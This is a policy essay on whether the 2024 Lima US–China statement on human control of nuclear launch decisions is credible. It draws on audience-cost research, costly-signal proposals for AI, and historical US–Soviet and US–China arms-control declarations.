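The United States gave up far less than China did by agreeing to the Lima sentence. Its nuclear-armed allies had already endorsed broader wording, and its own policy was public, while China had published no comparable policy. Although the two governments used identical words, the United States could learn more from China's statement than China could from the American one.

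The same considerations reduce the value of the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen. Xi may have agreed to it in conversation, but Beijing has not published a text that Moscow could resent or that other governments could later hold against China. Until it does, the United States has at most a private assurance, which an insincere government could have given just as easily as a sincere one.

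## Who punishes a leader for breaking a public pledge

A published pledge can be more convincing than a private assurance because people in the leader's own country may punish him for breaking it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Most of their research concerns threats to use force, whereas the US–China statements on AI are about restraint, and a government could break them in secret.

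### Fearon's argument

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides from moment to moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which rises as the public confrontation goes on.

Suppose one country has invaded another, and a president must decide whether to publicly threaten the invader with war. Saying nothing and accepting the invasion is worth 0 to him. If he makes the threat, the invader is equally likely to withdraw or stay. A withdrawal is worth 4 to the president. If the invader stays, the president must fight or back down, and backing down is worth −5 to him. The table shows what three kinds of president would do.

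| President | Value of fighting | If the invader stays | Average result of threatening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 1 | Fights | 2.5 | Threatens |
| Reluctant | −3 | Fights | 0.5 | Threatens |
| Unwilling | −8 | Backs down | −0.5 | Stays silent |

Without the audience cost, the unwilling president would also make the threat, since he could back down without penalty and would gain 2 on average. With the audience cost, the invader can infer that a president who makes the threat will fight. Before making the threat, the reluctant president would rather concede than fight (0 against −3), but afterward he would rather fight than back down (−3 against −5).

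Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this tying hands and distinguished it from sinking costs. Tying hands hurts a leader only if he fails to do what he said, whereas he bears sunk costs, such as those of mobilizing troops, up front and whatever he does next. Publishing a sentence about human control has very little upfront cost, so it could reassure a rival mainly by tying the leader's hands.

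The argument is weaker for a promise of restraint. The unwilling president stays silent because the invader might soon test any threat he made, but a president who promises human control while planning to automate launch decisions faces no similar test. He suffers only if someone discovers the breach while his country can still punish him. If he values automation at 2 and the harm from a scandal at 6, the promise restrains him only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. At one in five, the expected penalty is 1.2, so he breaks the promise. He loses nothing by making the promise, so China could not infer from it that he meant to keep it.

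### Experiments on broken threats

Audience costs are hard to observe because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid threats he might not carry out. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, in which they describe an imaginary crisis and vary what the president does. In the experiments Tomz (2007) reports in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, one country invades its neighbour, and the American president either stays out from the start or threatens to intervene and then does not.

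Tomz's respondents judged the president more harshly if he had made an empty threat. Tomz varied the circumstances, including the invader's motive and the American interests at stake, and found a penalty across a wide range of them. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. According to Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, 72 per cent of Tomz's respondents based their disapproval on the president's inconsistency. The figure was 61 per cent without those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation.

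A president can reduce the penalty by giving a reason. According to Levy and colleagues, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that respondents punished a president less when told that new information had led him to change course. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 article, found that people punish empty threats regardless of party, and that both Trump and Barack Obama could soften the punishment by citing America's interest. A president who wanted to drop a pledge on AI could use either excuse. For example, he could cite secret intelligence about Chinese systems, which voters could not check.

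Researchers also disagree about what the public is punishing. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated two reasons for disapproving of a president who makes an empty threat. Some people object to the inconsistency, while others object to the threat of force itself, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. A person who dislikes military threats would think worse of the president even if he had carried this one out. Earlier experiments compared making an empty threat with staying out, which adds the two penalties together, so they may have overestimated how much people care about consistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also criticizes the scenarios in earlier surveys for conflating different things.

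A promise to keep humans in control threatens nobody, so the public should not punish a leader for belligerence in making it. If the leader breaks it, any punishment would come because people dislike the inconsistency or the new policy. Kertzer and Brutger also found that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency, so a president whose supporters cared mainly about staying ahead of China might lose little of their support.

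### Audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They argue that leaders avoid threats that clearly commit them and almost always keep room to retreat. They also think citizens care more about a policy's substance than about whether it matches the leader's earlier words. In none of their cases did a public that wanted to avoid confrontation punish a leader for an empty threat. Where they did find audience costs, the public had already wanted a hard line, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the broken word or the retreat.

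The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion after examining a dozen great-power crises and finding no evidence of audience costs, according to the Wikipedia article *Audience cost*. Defenders of the theory can reply that the largest costs never appear in the historical record because leaders avoid them. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that most of the positive evidence comes from hypothetical crises.

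Snyder and Borghard's point about room to retreat applies to the Lima sentence. Leaders have warned of unspecified "grave consequences" far more often than they have threatened particular military action, and a vague warning is easy to reinterpret later. "Human control" is vague in the same way. A president who had automated everything except a final confirmation could claim that a human was still in control, and his critics would have to win an argument about what "human control" means before they could accuse him of breaking his word.

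Snyder and Borghard also find that authoritarian governments do not see domestic pressure on democratic leaders the way the theory assumes. An American pledge can constrain a president without reassuring Beijing if Chinese officials doubt that American voters would enforce it.

### From threats to promises of restraint

Levy and colleagues tested whether people also punish a leader who promises restraint and then uses force. They used Tomz's invasion scenario and divided 2,226 respondents into six groups of similar size. In some groups, the president said the United States would stay out, and then either kept his word or sent troops. In others, he threatened to intervene, and then either did so or backed down. For each kind of broken commitment, another group read that he had changed his mind because of new information.

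The president lost support among respondents for breaking either commitment, but he lost more for abandoning a threat than for entering a war he had promised to avoid. New information reduced the penalty for entering the war and turned the penalty for abandoning the threat into a gain in support. Concern about the credibility of future American promises explained much of the punishment in both cases.

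Like the Lima sentence, the promise in this experiment did not depend on the other country's behaviour and was addressed to the president's own public at least as much as to a foreign government. But the president broke it by going to war, which everyone would notice.

Experiments on international agreements also suggest that people's policy views limit the penalty for breaking a pledge. In *Promises or Policies?*, Stephen Chaudoin (2014) told some respondents that a trade restriction would violate an agreement. This made people with no firm opinion on trade view the restriction less favorably, but had little effect on those who already had one. If the same is true of AI, voters who strongly want an American lead would be unlikely to object to breaking a pledge that stood in its way.

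According to Patell and Guest, Takei concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest are more sceptical, doubting that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. They still expect some penalty, because a state that ruined its reputation would lose the advantages of being trusted.

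Voters might punish a president for handing launch decisions to a machine even if he had never promised not to, because a malfunction could kill them. The audience cost is only the additional anger at the broken pledge, which could be small compared with the fear of an accident.

The public could not punish a breach that stayed secret. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) traces audience costs to what citizens can learn about a policy from the opposition and the media. Opposition politicians may distort what they know for political gain, and reporting can be unreliable or biased. If neither the opposition nor the media knew about a change to classified launch software, they could not inform the public. Officials with access to the secret could resign or object in private, which might restrain a president, but a leak might come only after the president had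 left office.

Even a breach that became public might at first have a small audience. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that when an issue attracts little attention, only interest groups and the attentive public can punish the government. For the Lima sentence, that probably means arms control organizations, specialists and a few legislators. The audience would grow quickly if newspapers reported that a computer could now start a nuclear war, but it would probably stay small if the government had only weakened a human check in a way that was hard to explain briefly.

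### Whether Chinese leaders face audience costs

Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage in signalling because their leaders answer to voters. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tests this idea by estimating audience costs for 125 countries from data on interstate disputes. Higher audience costs can make a government's words more credible, but the paper finds that they also encourage it to start disputes, because it is then more likely to stand firm and its opponent is more likely to back down.

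Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that a leader can face audience costs without elections. Powerful insiders must be able to coordinate against him and must disapprove of his backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that these insiders might act. She expected these conditions to hold in many one-party states, but not where one man controls the institutions that could remove him. In China, senior members of the Communist Party could in principle punish a leader. But China abolished its limit of two presidential terms in 2018, and power has become more concentrated in Xi's hands since Weeks wrote, so her argument gives less reason to expect audience costs there than it did in 2008.

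Jessica Chen Weiss examined a different source of pressure, nationalist protest, in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013). She argued that the government takes a risk when it allows people to demonstrate against a foreign country, because the crowds may turn on it. Foreign diplomats can then see that a concession would be dangerous. China allowed protests in 1999 after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented protests and thereby signalled that it was willing to compromise.

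Snyder and Borghard would not count this as an audience cost in Fearon's sense, since the protesters want a tough policy whether or not the leader has promised one. Crowds in Beijing also seem unlikely to demand that officers remain in charge of the country's missiles. If the public learned that the United States had automated its launch decisions, nationalists would be more likely to call for China to do the same than to hold Xi to his statement.

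Chinese opinion may still constrain the government in a confrontation. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about an imagined crisis with Japan over disputed islands. They found that some justifications for backing down, such as an appeal to China's peaceful identity, reduced disapproval. A government that controls the press is well placed to spread such justifications. The experiment concerned retreat from a confrontation, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese citizens would react if their government broke a promise of restraint.

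### Biden, Xi and Bessent as speakers

In Lima, Biden had almost no way to bind himself to the pledge through the threat of punishment by voters. He was leaving office in two months, so voters could not remove him if a later government broke it. They would also have little reason to accuse Trump of inconsistency, since he had not made the statement. Trump's administration has since repeated at the UN the broader American policy on human control, but few voters are likely to have heard of it.

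Patell and Guest call this difficulty the "type shift problem". A state's aims can change with its leaders, but standard signalling models give each state a fixed type, such as willing or unwilling to exploit an advantage, which a good signal reveals for the rest of the game. Suppose China was convinced by Lima that Biden wanted people to control launch decisions, but thought each new president had a one-in-five chance of abandoning the policy for good. Its confidence that the policy was still in force would fall to 80 per cent after one change of president and 64 per cent after two. A new statement by each president would help restore that confidence, which is partly why Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy.

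Unlike Biden, Xi has stayed in office, so he could still be held responsible for breaking the pledge he made for China. Foreign leaders would also have to deal with him again, which gives him more reason than Biden had to protect his reputation abroad. But he has no set term, which makes him harder to punish at home. His words are a better guide to Chinese policy because he is still in power, but only as long as he doesn't change his mind.

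Bessent's television account of the Shenzhen understanding has less force than a statement by either president would. An audience cost falls on the leader who made the commitment, but Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", and Beijing has published no pledge by Xi on military decisions that Chinese citizens could hold him to. If the United States later launched a major operation without human involvement, Trump could say that his Treasury secretary had misdescribed the conversation, or that the operation was not "major". Bessent might be embarrassed or lose his job. Trump would risk much more if he stated the rule himself, since the experiments on empty threats suggest that voters notice when presidents contradict themselves.

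### Costlier signals on AI

Analysts have proposed ways to give an insincere government more to lose by making statements about AI. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied four kinds of costly signal from earlier work by Quek to AI. Patell and Guest use the same four in their study of American restraint.

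| Signal | When the government pays | Examples in *Decoding Intentions* | Patell and Guest's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, pledges to test models | Voters may not punish the breach |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing of algorithms, testing facilities | An aggressive state would pay too |
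| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible costs | Now, but good conduct recovers some of the cost | More interpretable models | The cost may be too small to matter |

Patell and Guest object that an aggressive state that expects AI to give it lasting dominance would accept the same sunk and installment costs as a peaceful state to appear harmless. It has even more reason than a peaceful state to avoid being attacked before it gets there. The objection is less serious for nuclear launch decisions, because automating them offers no comparable gain.

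Whatever its expense, continuing verification also makes a breach more likely to be discovered. In the earlier example, automation was worth 2 to the president and the penalty from a scandal was 6. If inspections raised the chance of discovery from one in five to one in two, the expected penalty would rise from 1.2 to 3, and he would keep his promise. However, neither government is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command.

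Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because they don't depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a breach. The United States could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its commitment. They concede that this is far outside normal policy and that the sum might be too small to restrain a government with much to gain. Someone would also have to decide whether a violation had occurred.

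They also propose changes to the AI systems themselves. Hardware could limit what a system can do, although the technology may take several years to develop. A simpler option is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around it, and a stronger one if institutional rules made the passage hard to remove. If the specification were published, China could see when its wording changed, but could not tell from the wording whether the system followed it.

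## US–Soviet declarations and the treaties that did or did not follow

The United States has a longer record of exchanging promises with Moscow than with Beijing. Between 1963 and 2022, it made many unenforceable statements of restraint alongside the Soviet Union, and later Russia. Seven of them are comparable to the Lima sentence. Some were parallel statements, as at Lima, while others were joint texts or began as one government's pledge. Three were followed by a treaty within four years, and the other four never became binding as a whole.

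### Weapons in orbit, 1963

In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit and would not start one. He also warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union armed space, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy (Buono, 2025). An internal paper, since published by the State Department, was more explicit, recommending that the United States keep such weapons out of space "so long as the USSR refrains".

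The Soviet government turned down the first American approach that October, insisting that any ban come with the removal of American bases from Europe and Asia. Within a year it had dropped the condition, after the Cuban missile crisis and a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. On 19 September 1963, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to reach an agreement with Washington to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. President John F. Kennedy stated the same aim there the next day.

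Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement, but the Americans preferred a looser form. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the Soviet draft of a joint declaration too formal. A colleague who had just spoken to Kennedy said the president was "dubious about anything that looked like two agreed statements" and preferred a General Assembly resolution, which would avoid trouble with Congress. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* reports that senior officials concluded that each government would support the resolution in its own statement. The two statements would not be identical, but the governments would show them to each other first. The next day Kennedy told reporters that there was "no agreement" but that the two countries' views coincided,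 according to Real Time 1960s, a website that retells the decade's news.

The officials also discussed how the United States could withdraw. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department asked why a mere declaration of intentions needed a termination clause. Others wanted something on the public record. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting says that an American statement was to replace the clause. When Nitze suggested telling Congress that the resolution was not an obligation, Rusk warned that the Soviets would use the same argument. He preferred to say that the two countries were starting at the bottom of a ladder of obligations and would see how far up they went.

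The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, by acclamation on 17 October 1963. The resolution welcomed both governments' expressions of "their intention not to station" such weapons in space and called on all states to refrain from doing so. The text did not make either government's restraint depend on the other's, but in practice both treated it as conditional, much like the joint moratorium on nuclear tests that the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* dates to 1958.

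Because nobody could inspect an orbiting satellite, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, relied on counting objects in orbit. There would normally be few, so 100 to 500 would be a reason to worry. A force large enough to matter would probably be noticed, even if a single hidden bomb might not be.

A dispute in 1965 tested the arrangement. The Soviet army twice paraded what it called orbital rockets through Moscow, and a marshal announced that their warheads could strike on "the first or any other loop around the earth". The American response appears in the NRO's *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a briefing paper that the American spy satellite agency later released. The United States told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the parades seemed contrary to the spirit of the resolution, but did not allege a violation. Dobrynin replied that the resolution prohibited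 launching such weapons, not building them, and complained about an American plan for a military space station. He said his government would keep complying "on the understanding, of course, that other states will adhere to the same position". About a month after the exchange began, Washington announced publicly that it had received Soviet assurances.

The Outer Space Treaty, which the two countries signed in January 1967, made the promise binding. The declaration probably made the treaty quicker to write, since negotiators copied some provisions from UN resolutions almost word for word, but it probably did not determine whether there would be a treaty. The earlier thaw cannot explain the treaty by itself, because the Vietnam War had ended much of the goodwill of 1963 by 1966. The approaching moon landings were the immediate reason for a treaty, and the American draft at first covered only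 the moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet draft covered all of space, which the Americans quickly accepted because it did not interfere with their plans. Both governments also still saw little use for bombs in orbit, which could explain the declaration, the restraint and the treaty alike.

The treaty did not close the gap that Dobrynin had pointed out. In 1967 the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that for that reason it did not violate the treaty.

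### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the armed forces to dispose of their stocks. He set no condition, and the Soviet Union made no matching pledge. His officials considered the weapons unpredictable and thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, so the United States gave up little that it valued.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, has no provision for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Compliance was also hard to judge from outside, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much of the same equipment.

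Nixon's decision did more to bring about a treaty than the statements on space had. Britain had already submitted a draft convention in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles when he announced his decision. Because the United States had just given up its biological weapons, it lost nothing by signing. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together and did not accept a separate treaty on biological weapons until March 1971. By then the two countries were also negotiating limits on nuclear missiles, so improving relations may explain the Soviet change of mind just as well as Nixon's example does.

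In the years after signing, the Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale, setting up a network of laboratories and factories under civilian cover. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement, which shows that even a genuine and substantial act of restraint can fail to reassure a rival that cannot check it.

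### One sentence in 1985 and 2022

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the two sides "agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said they would not seek military superiority. The sentence about nuclear war sets no condition. It states a shared belief, and satellites could not verify whether either leader held it.

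Gorbachev repeatedly emphasized the sentence when he got home, according to the National Security Archive (2005), while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had not given up his missile defence programme. The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, endorsed the sentence with its halves reversed. In the English translation, nuclear war "must never be unleashed", and there can be no winners in it.

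Two years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. At the summit where they signed the treaty, the leaders repeated the 1985 sentence in their closing statement, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*.

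The sentence probably had little to do with the treaty. Negotiators had discussed intermediate-range missiles from 1981 to 1983 and had resumed in March 1985, eight months before the summit. Elsewhere in the Geneva statement, the leaders agreed to accelerate those talks and accepted the idea of an interim deal on these missiles. If the statement helped, it was more likely through these instructions to negotiators. The decisive step came in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for one on missile defence. The sentence and the treaty look more like two results of the same change in Soviet policy, though the sentence could plausibly have helped Gorbachev justify missile cuts to his own generals, because a country that cannot win a nuclear war has less use for extra missiles.

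The later history of the sentence supports this view. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, notes that Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021. The five recognized nuclear powers, including China, adopted it in the January 2022 joint statement described earlier, and also said they intended to maintain and strengthen their national measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on heightened readiness.

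No treaty followed the 2022 statement. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders used the sentence again in Shenzhen in 2026. The words were the same in 1985 and 2022, so they cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

### Fissile material, 1964

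On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced a cut in enriched uranium production. Together with earlier reductions, it would lower American output of plutonium by 20 per cent and of enriched uranium by 40 per cent, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev released a statement in Moscow at the same time. He promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to substantially cut production of uranium-235 for weapons over several years, but he gave no percentage.

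Of the US–Soviet cases, this one comes nearest to a mirrored declaration. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev wrote of "our parallel statements" and agreed that each leader would mention having heard from the other. Hansard (1964), the record of the British parliament, shows that Britain joined in with a statement that its production had always been much smaller.

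None of the cuts depended on another country's cuts. In January, Johnson had offered to shut more plants "if and when the Soviet Union does the same", plant by plant and with inspection on both sides, but the Soviet Union did not take up the offer. Real Time 1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York* points out that the arrangement the Soviet Union accepted three months later had no inspection. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how much the promised cut would reduce its total output. Satellites could show whether construction of a reactor had stopped, but not how much uranium an enrichment plant was producing.

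The United States also gave up little, as Johnson described the material as "unneeded". Presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Barack Obama sought a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2010), but none obtained one. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power six months after his announcement, but a treaty would have been difficult even if he had stayed, because the two sides had disagreed about inspection for years.

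### The Basic Principles of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972. They promised to exercise restraint and to do their utmost to avoid military confrontation. They also declared that trying to gain a unilateral advantage at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims. The duties were mutual, but the text did not release one side if the other broke them.

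The two countries' behaviour in the Middle East or Africa was easy to see, but it was hard to decide whether it counted as restraint. The document based relations on "peaceful coexistence", a Soviet phrase. In the 1963 speech that offered a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, Soviet foreign minister Gromyko had said that coexistence ruled out war but that communists would continue a "relentless struggle" for their ideals. Many Americans saw Soviet support for revolutionary movements as the kind of advantage-seeking that Brezhnev had renounced.

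The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours exposed the disagreement. Soviet leaders learned of the coming attack a few days in advance and did not warn Washington. When they later threatened to send troops to the region on their own, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Each government could accuse the other of seeking an advantage, and the Principles included no way to settle the dispute.

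In June 1973 the two countries signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which required urgent consultations if a nuclear conflict threatened. It made some of their earlier statements about nuclear war legally binding. The broader rules of restraint, which would have demanded more of both governments, remained political commitments.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears about who controlled Soviet warheads. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev responded with similar measures on 5 October. Bush and Yeltsin announced further steps on consecutive days in January 1992.

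Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States would act on its own and challenge Moscow to do something comparable. Bush gave the Soviet leaders only a few hours' notice and did not negotiate the measures with them. According to Koch, only two parts of Bush's plan required reciprocity, a proposed dialogue and a formal agreement that became START II. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in 1993, but it never entered into force, while the measures that did not depend on an agreement took effect.

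The American measures took effect quickly. Koch's longer study (2012) describes how B-1 bomber crews in North Dakota taxied their aircraft away from the alert area the next morning. By that evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

Outsiders could see empty alert areas but could not count warheads in Russian storage depots, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, re-examined the initiatives as formal US–Russian arms control was breaking down. The initiatives need no ratification, which makes them attractive at such a time but also lets either government reverse them without breaking a treaty.

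### Four explanations

The table compares the seven cases, with Lima added at the end. "Leaders stayed" means that the leaders who made the declaration were still in office when the treaty came, or stayed in office for about three years if no treaty came.

| Declaration | Did one pledge depend on the other? | Compliance visible | Little military value given up | Talks on the subject | Leaders stayed | What followed |
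|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit, 1963 | Not in the text, but in practice | Large deployments only | Yes | Contacts and a Mexican draft treaty | No | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Hardly | Yes, in American eyes | Yes | Yes | Convention, 1972, which Moscow broke |
| Nuclear war sentence, 1985 | No | No | Yes | Yes, on missiles | Yes | Missile treaty, 1987 |
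| Fissile material, 1964 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, but deadlocked | No | No treaty |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Mutual, not conditional | Yes, but the standard was vague | No | Partly | Only Brezhnev | Agreement on nuclear war, 1973; rules of restraint not binding |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | Mostly not | Bombers yes, warheads hardly | Mostly | Not on short-range weapons | No | Large cuts, not binding |
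| Nuclear war sentence, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | Mostly | No treaty |
| Lima, 2024 | No | Hardly | Yes | One session on AI | Only Xi | No treaty so far |

Whether outsiders could see compliance does not explain which declarations led to treaties. A convention on biological weapons followed even though outsiders could hardly see that work, while no treaty followed the 1991 bomber stand-down, which they could watch. Visibility seems to matter more for whether a state keeps a treaty. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons convention, which had no inspections, but destroyed its missiles under a treaty that had them.

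In six of the seven declarations, it was at least partly true that governments gave up little of military value, so this does not distinguish the successes from the failures. It may instead explain why governments were willing to make the declarations at all. Countries can also agree to a treaty that requires them to give up valuable weapons. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than 1,800 missiles, including some of its most modern.

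Whether leaders stayed in office explains the record somewhat better, since Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. But the Outer Space Treaty is a clear exception. Kennedy died five weeks after the General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, and Khrushchev lost power the next year, yet their successors kept the promise and made it binding. Most of the leaders behind the 2022 statement also stayed in office for years without producing a treaty.

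Whether talks were already under way best explains which declarations were followed by treaties. Negotiators were working on biological weapons in 1969 and on missiles in 1985, but nobody was negotiating a treaty on short-range warheads in 1991 or on avoiding nuclear war in 2022. The fissile material case shows that talks are not enough if they are stuck on inspection. A narrower explanation fits the cases even better: treaties followed when someone had already proposed a separate draft treaty on the subject. Mexico had done so for space weapons, Britain for biological weapons and the United States for intermediate-range missiles.

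That narrower version is not persuasive by itself, because it was fitted to cases whose outcomes were known. Three cases can be chosen from seven in 35 ways, so a factor with no influence that was present in three cases would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the three treaties exactly. Someone who considers a few dozen such factors can expect to find one that matches by chance.

The set has other weaknesses. It includes only well-known declarations and leaves out forgotten ones. It also leaves out treaties that no declaration preceded, which would show how often governments reach a treaty without one. The cases are not independent of each other, since two came out of the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and two use the same sentence. Several entries in the table are also matters of judgement. Counting the 1973 agreement as a treaty that followed the Basic Principles would give four successes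 and three failures, and would weaken the argument about draft treaties. Seven cases can still disprove strong claims. They show that a declaration can precede a treaty without inspection, that new leaders can keep an old promise, and that the same words can come before a disarmament treaty or an invasion.

### Where Lima fits

The Lima sentence is closest in content to the one about nuclear war, since in both, leaders affirm a principle that requires no concession from them and that no outsider can check. The 2022 statement is especially close, because China joined it and because preventing unintended use is one purpose of keeping humans in control. The circumstances were different in 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiators working on specific missiles and told them to hurry. Before Biden and Xi met in Lima, their governments had held one inconclusive meeting on AI, and the two leaders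 set no date for another.

The closest case in form and purpose is from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled their wording in advance and renounced something neither was planning to do, without inspection or a formal agreement. The outcome is encouraging for supporters of the Lima statement, because the 1963 promise survived changes of leadership in both countries and became law. When Soviet parades raised doubts in 1965, American diplomats could cite the agreed text of the resolution, and asking privately was enough to obtain a renewed assurance. Washington or Beijing could use the Lima statement the same way if the other appeared to be automating its launch procedures.

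But differences between the two cases make the same outcome less likely. In 1963 both governments expressed an intention, whereas at Lima the presidents affirmed a need. A fleet of armed satellites would have been far easier to notice than a change in software. American officials in 1963 avoided identical statements because they might look like an agreement. Lima's drafters used the same English words for the sentence on nuclear weapons, but this created no firmer commitment.

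The largest difference is at the United Nations. In 1963 Mexico submitted a resolution that the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated. Both supported it, and it moved their promise about space towards a treaty. In 2025 Mexico also submitted resolution 80/23, which built on the Lima sentence about nuclear command, but the United States opposed it and China abstained.

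## Earlier matched pledges between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China exchanged comparable promises before Lima, and enough time has passed to see the outcome of each. In 1998 they agreed not to target nuclear weapons at each other, in 2014 they jointly announced climate targets, and in 2015 they renounced cyber theft of trade secrets.

### Nuclear targeting, 1998

A long-range missile needs coordinates to hit a target. To detarget it, a crew removes them from its guidance system or replaces them with those of a harmless point, such as one in the open ocean. The missile and its warhead stay ready for use.

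The Clinton administration had sought a detargeting agreement before Chinese President Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October 1997. The attempt failed because China also wanted a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998). American officials refused, partly because Asian allies relied on American nuclear protection. The United States had also long dismissed no-first-use pledges as unverifiable, although the detargeting pledge it wanted was equally unverifiable.

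Clinton and Jiang announced a nuclear detargeting agreement in Beijing on 27 June 1998. It did not include a mutual no-first-use pledge. According to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), the two countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". The Chinese account in Beijing Review (2009) is nearly identical. "Strategic" usually means long-range, so the pledge arguably did not cover shorter-range Chinese missiles that could reach American bases in Asia.

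When a reporter asked whether the United States had made concessions on first use, Clinton replied that it had not changed its position, according to the White House transcript *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). He said detargeting would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual trust, and send a helpful signal after the recent nuclear tests in India and Pakistan. Jiang restated the detargeting decision, said "full stop", and then restated China's own promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China had thus dropped its condition but kept no first use as a unilateral pledge.

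Clinton's claim about accidents was too strong. Detargeting cannot prevent an accidental launch, though it may change where the missile lands. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review claims only that a missile launched by accident would land in the ocean.

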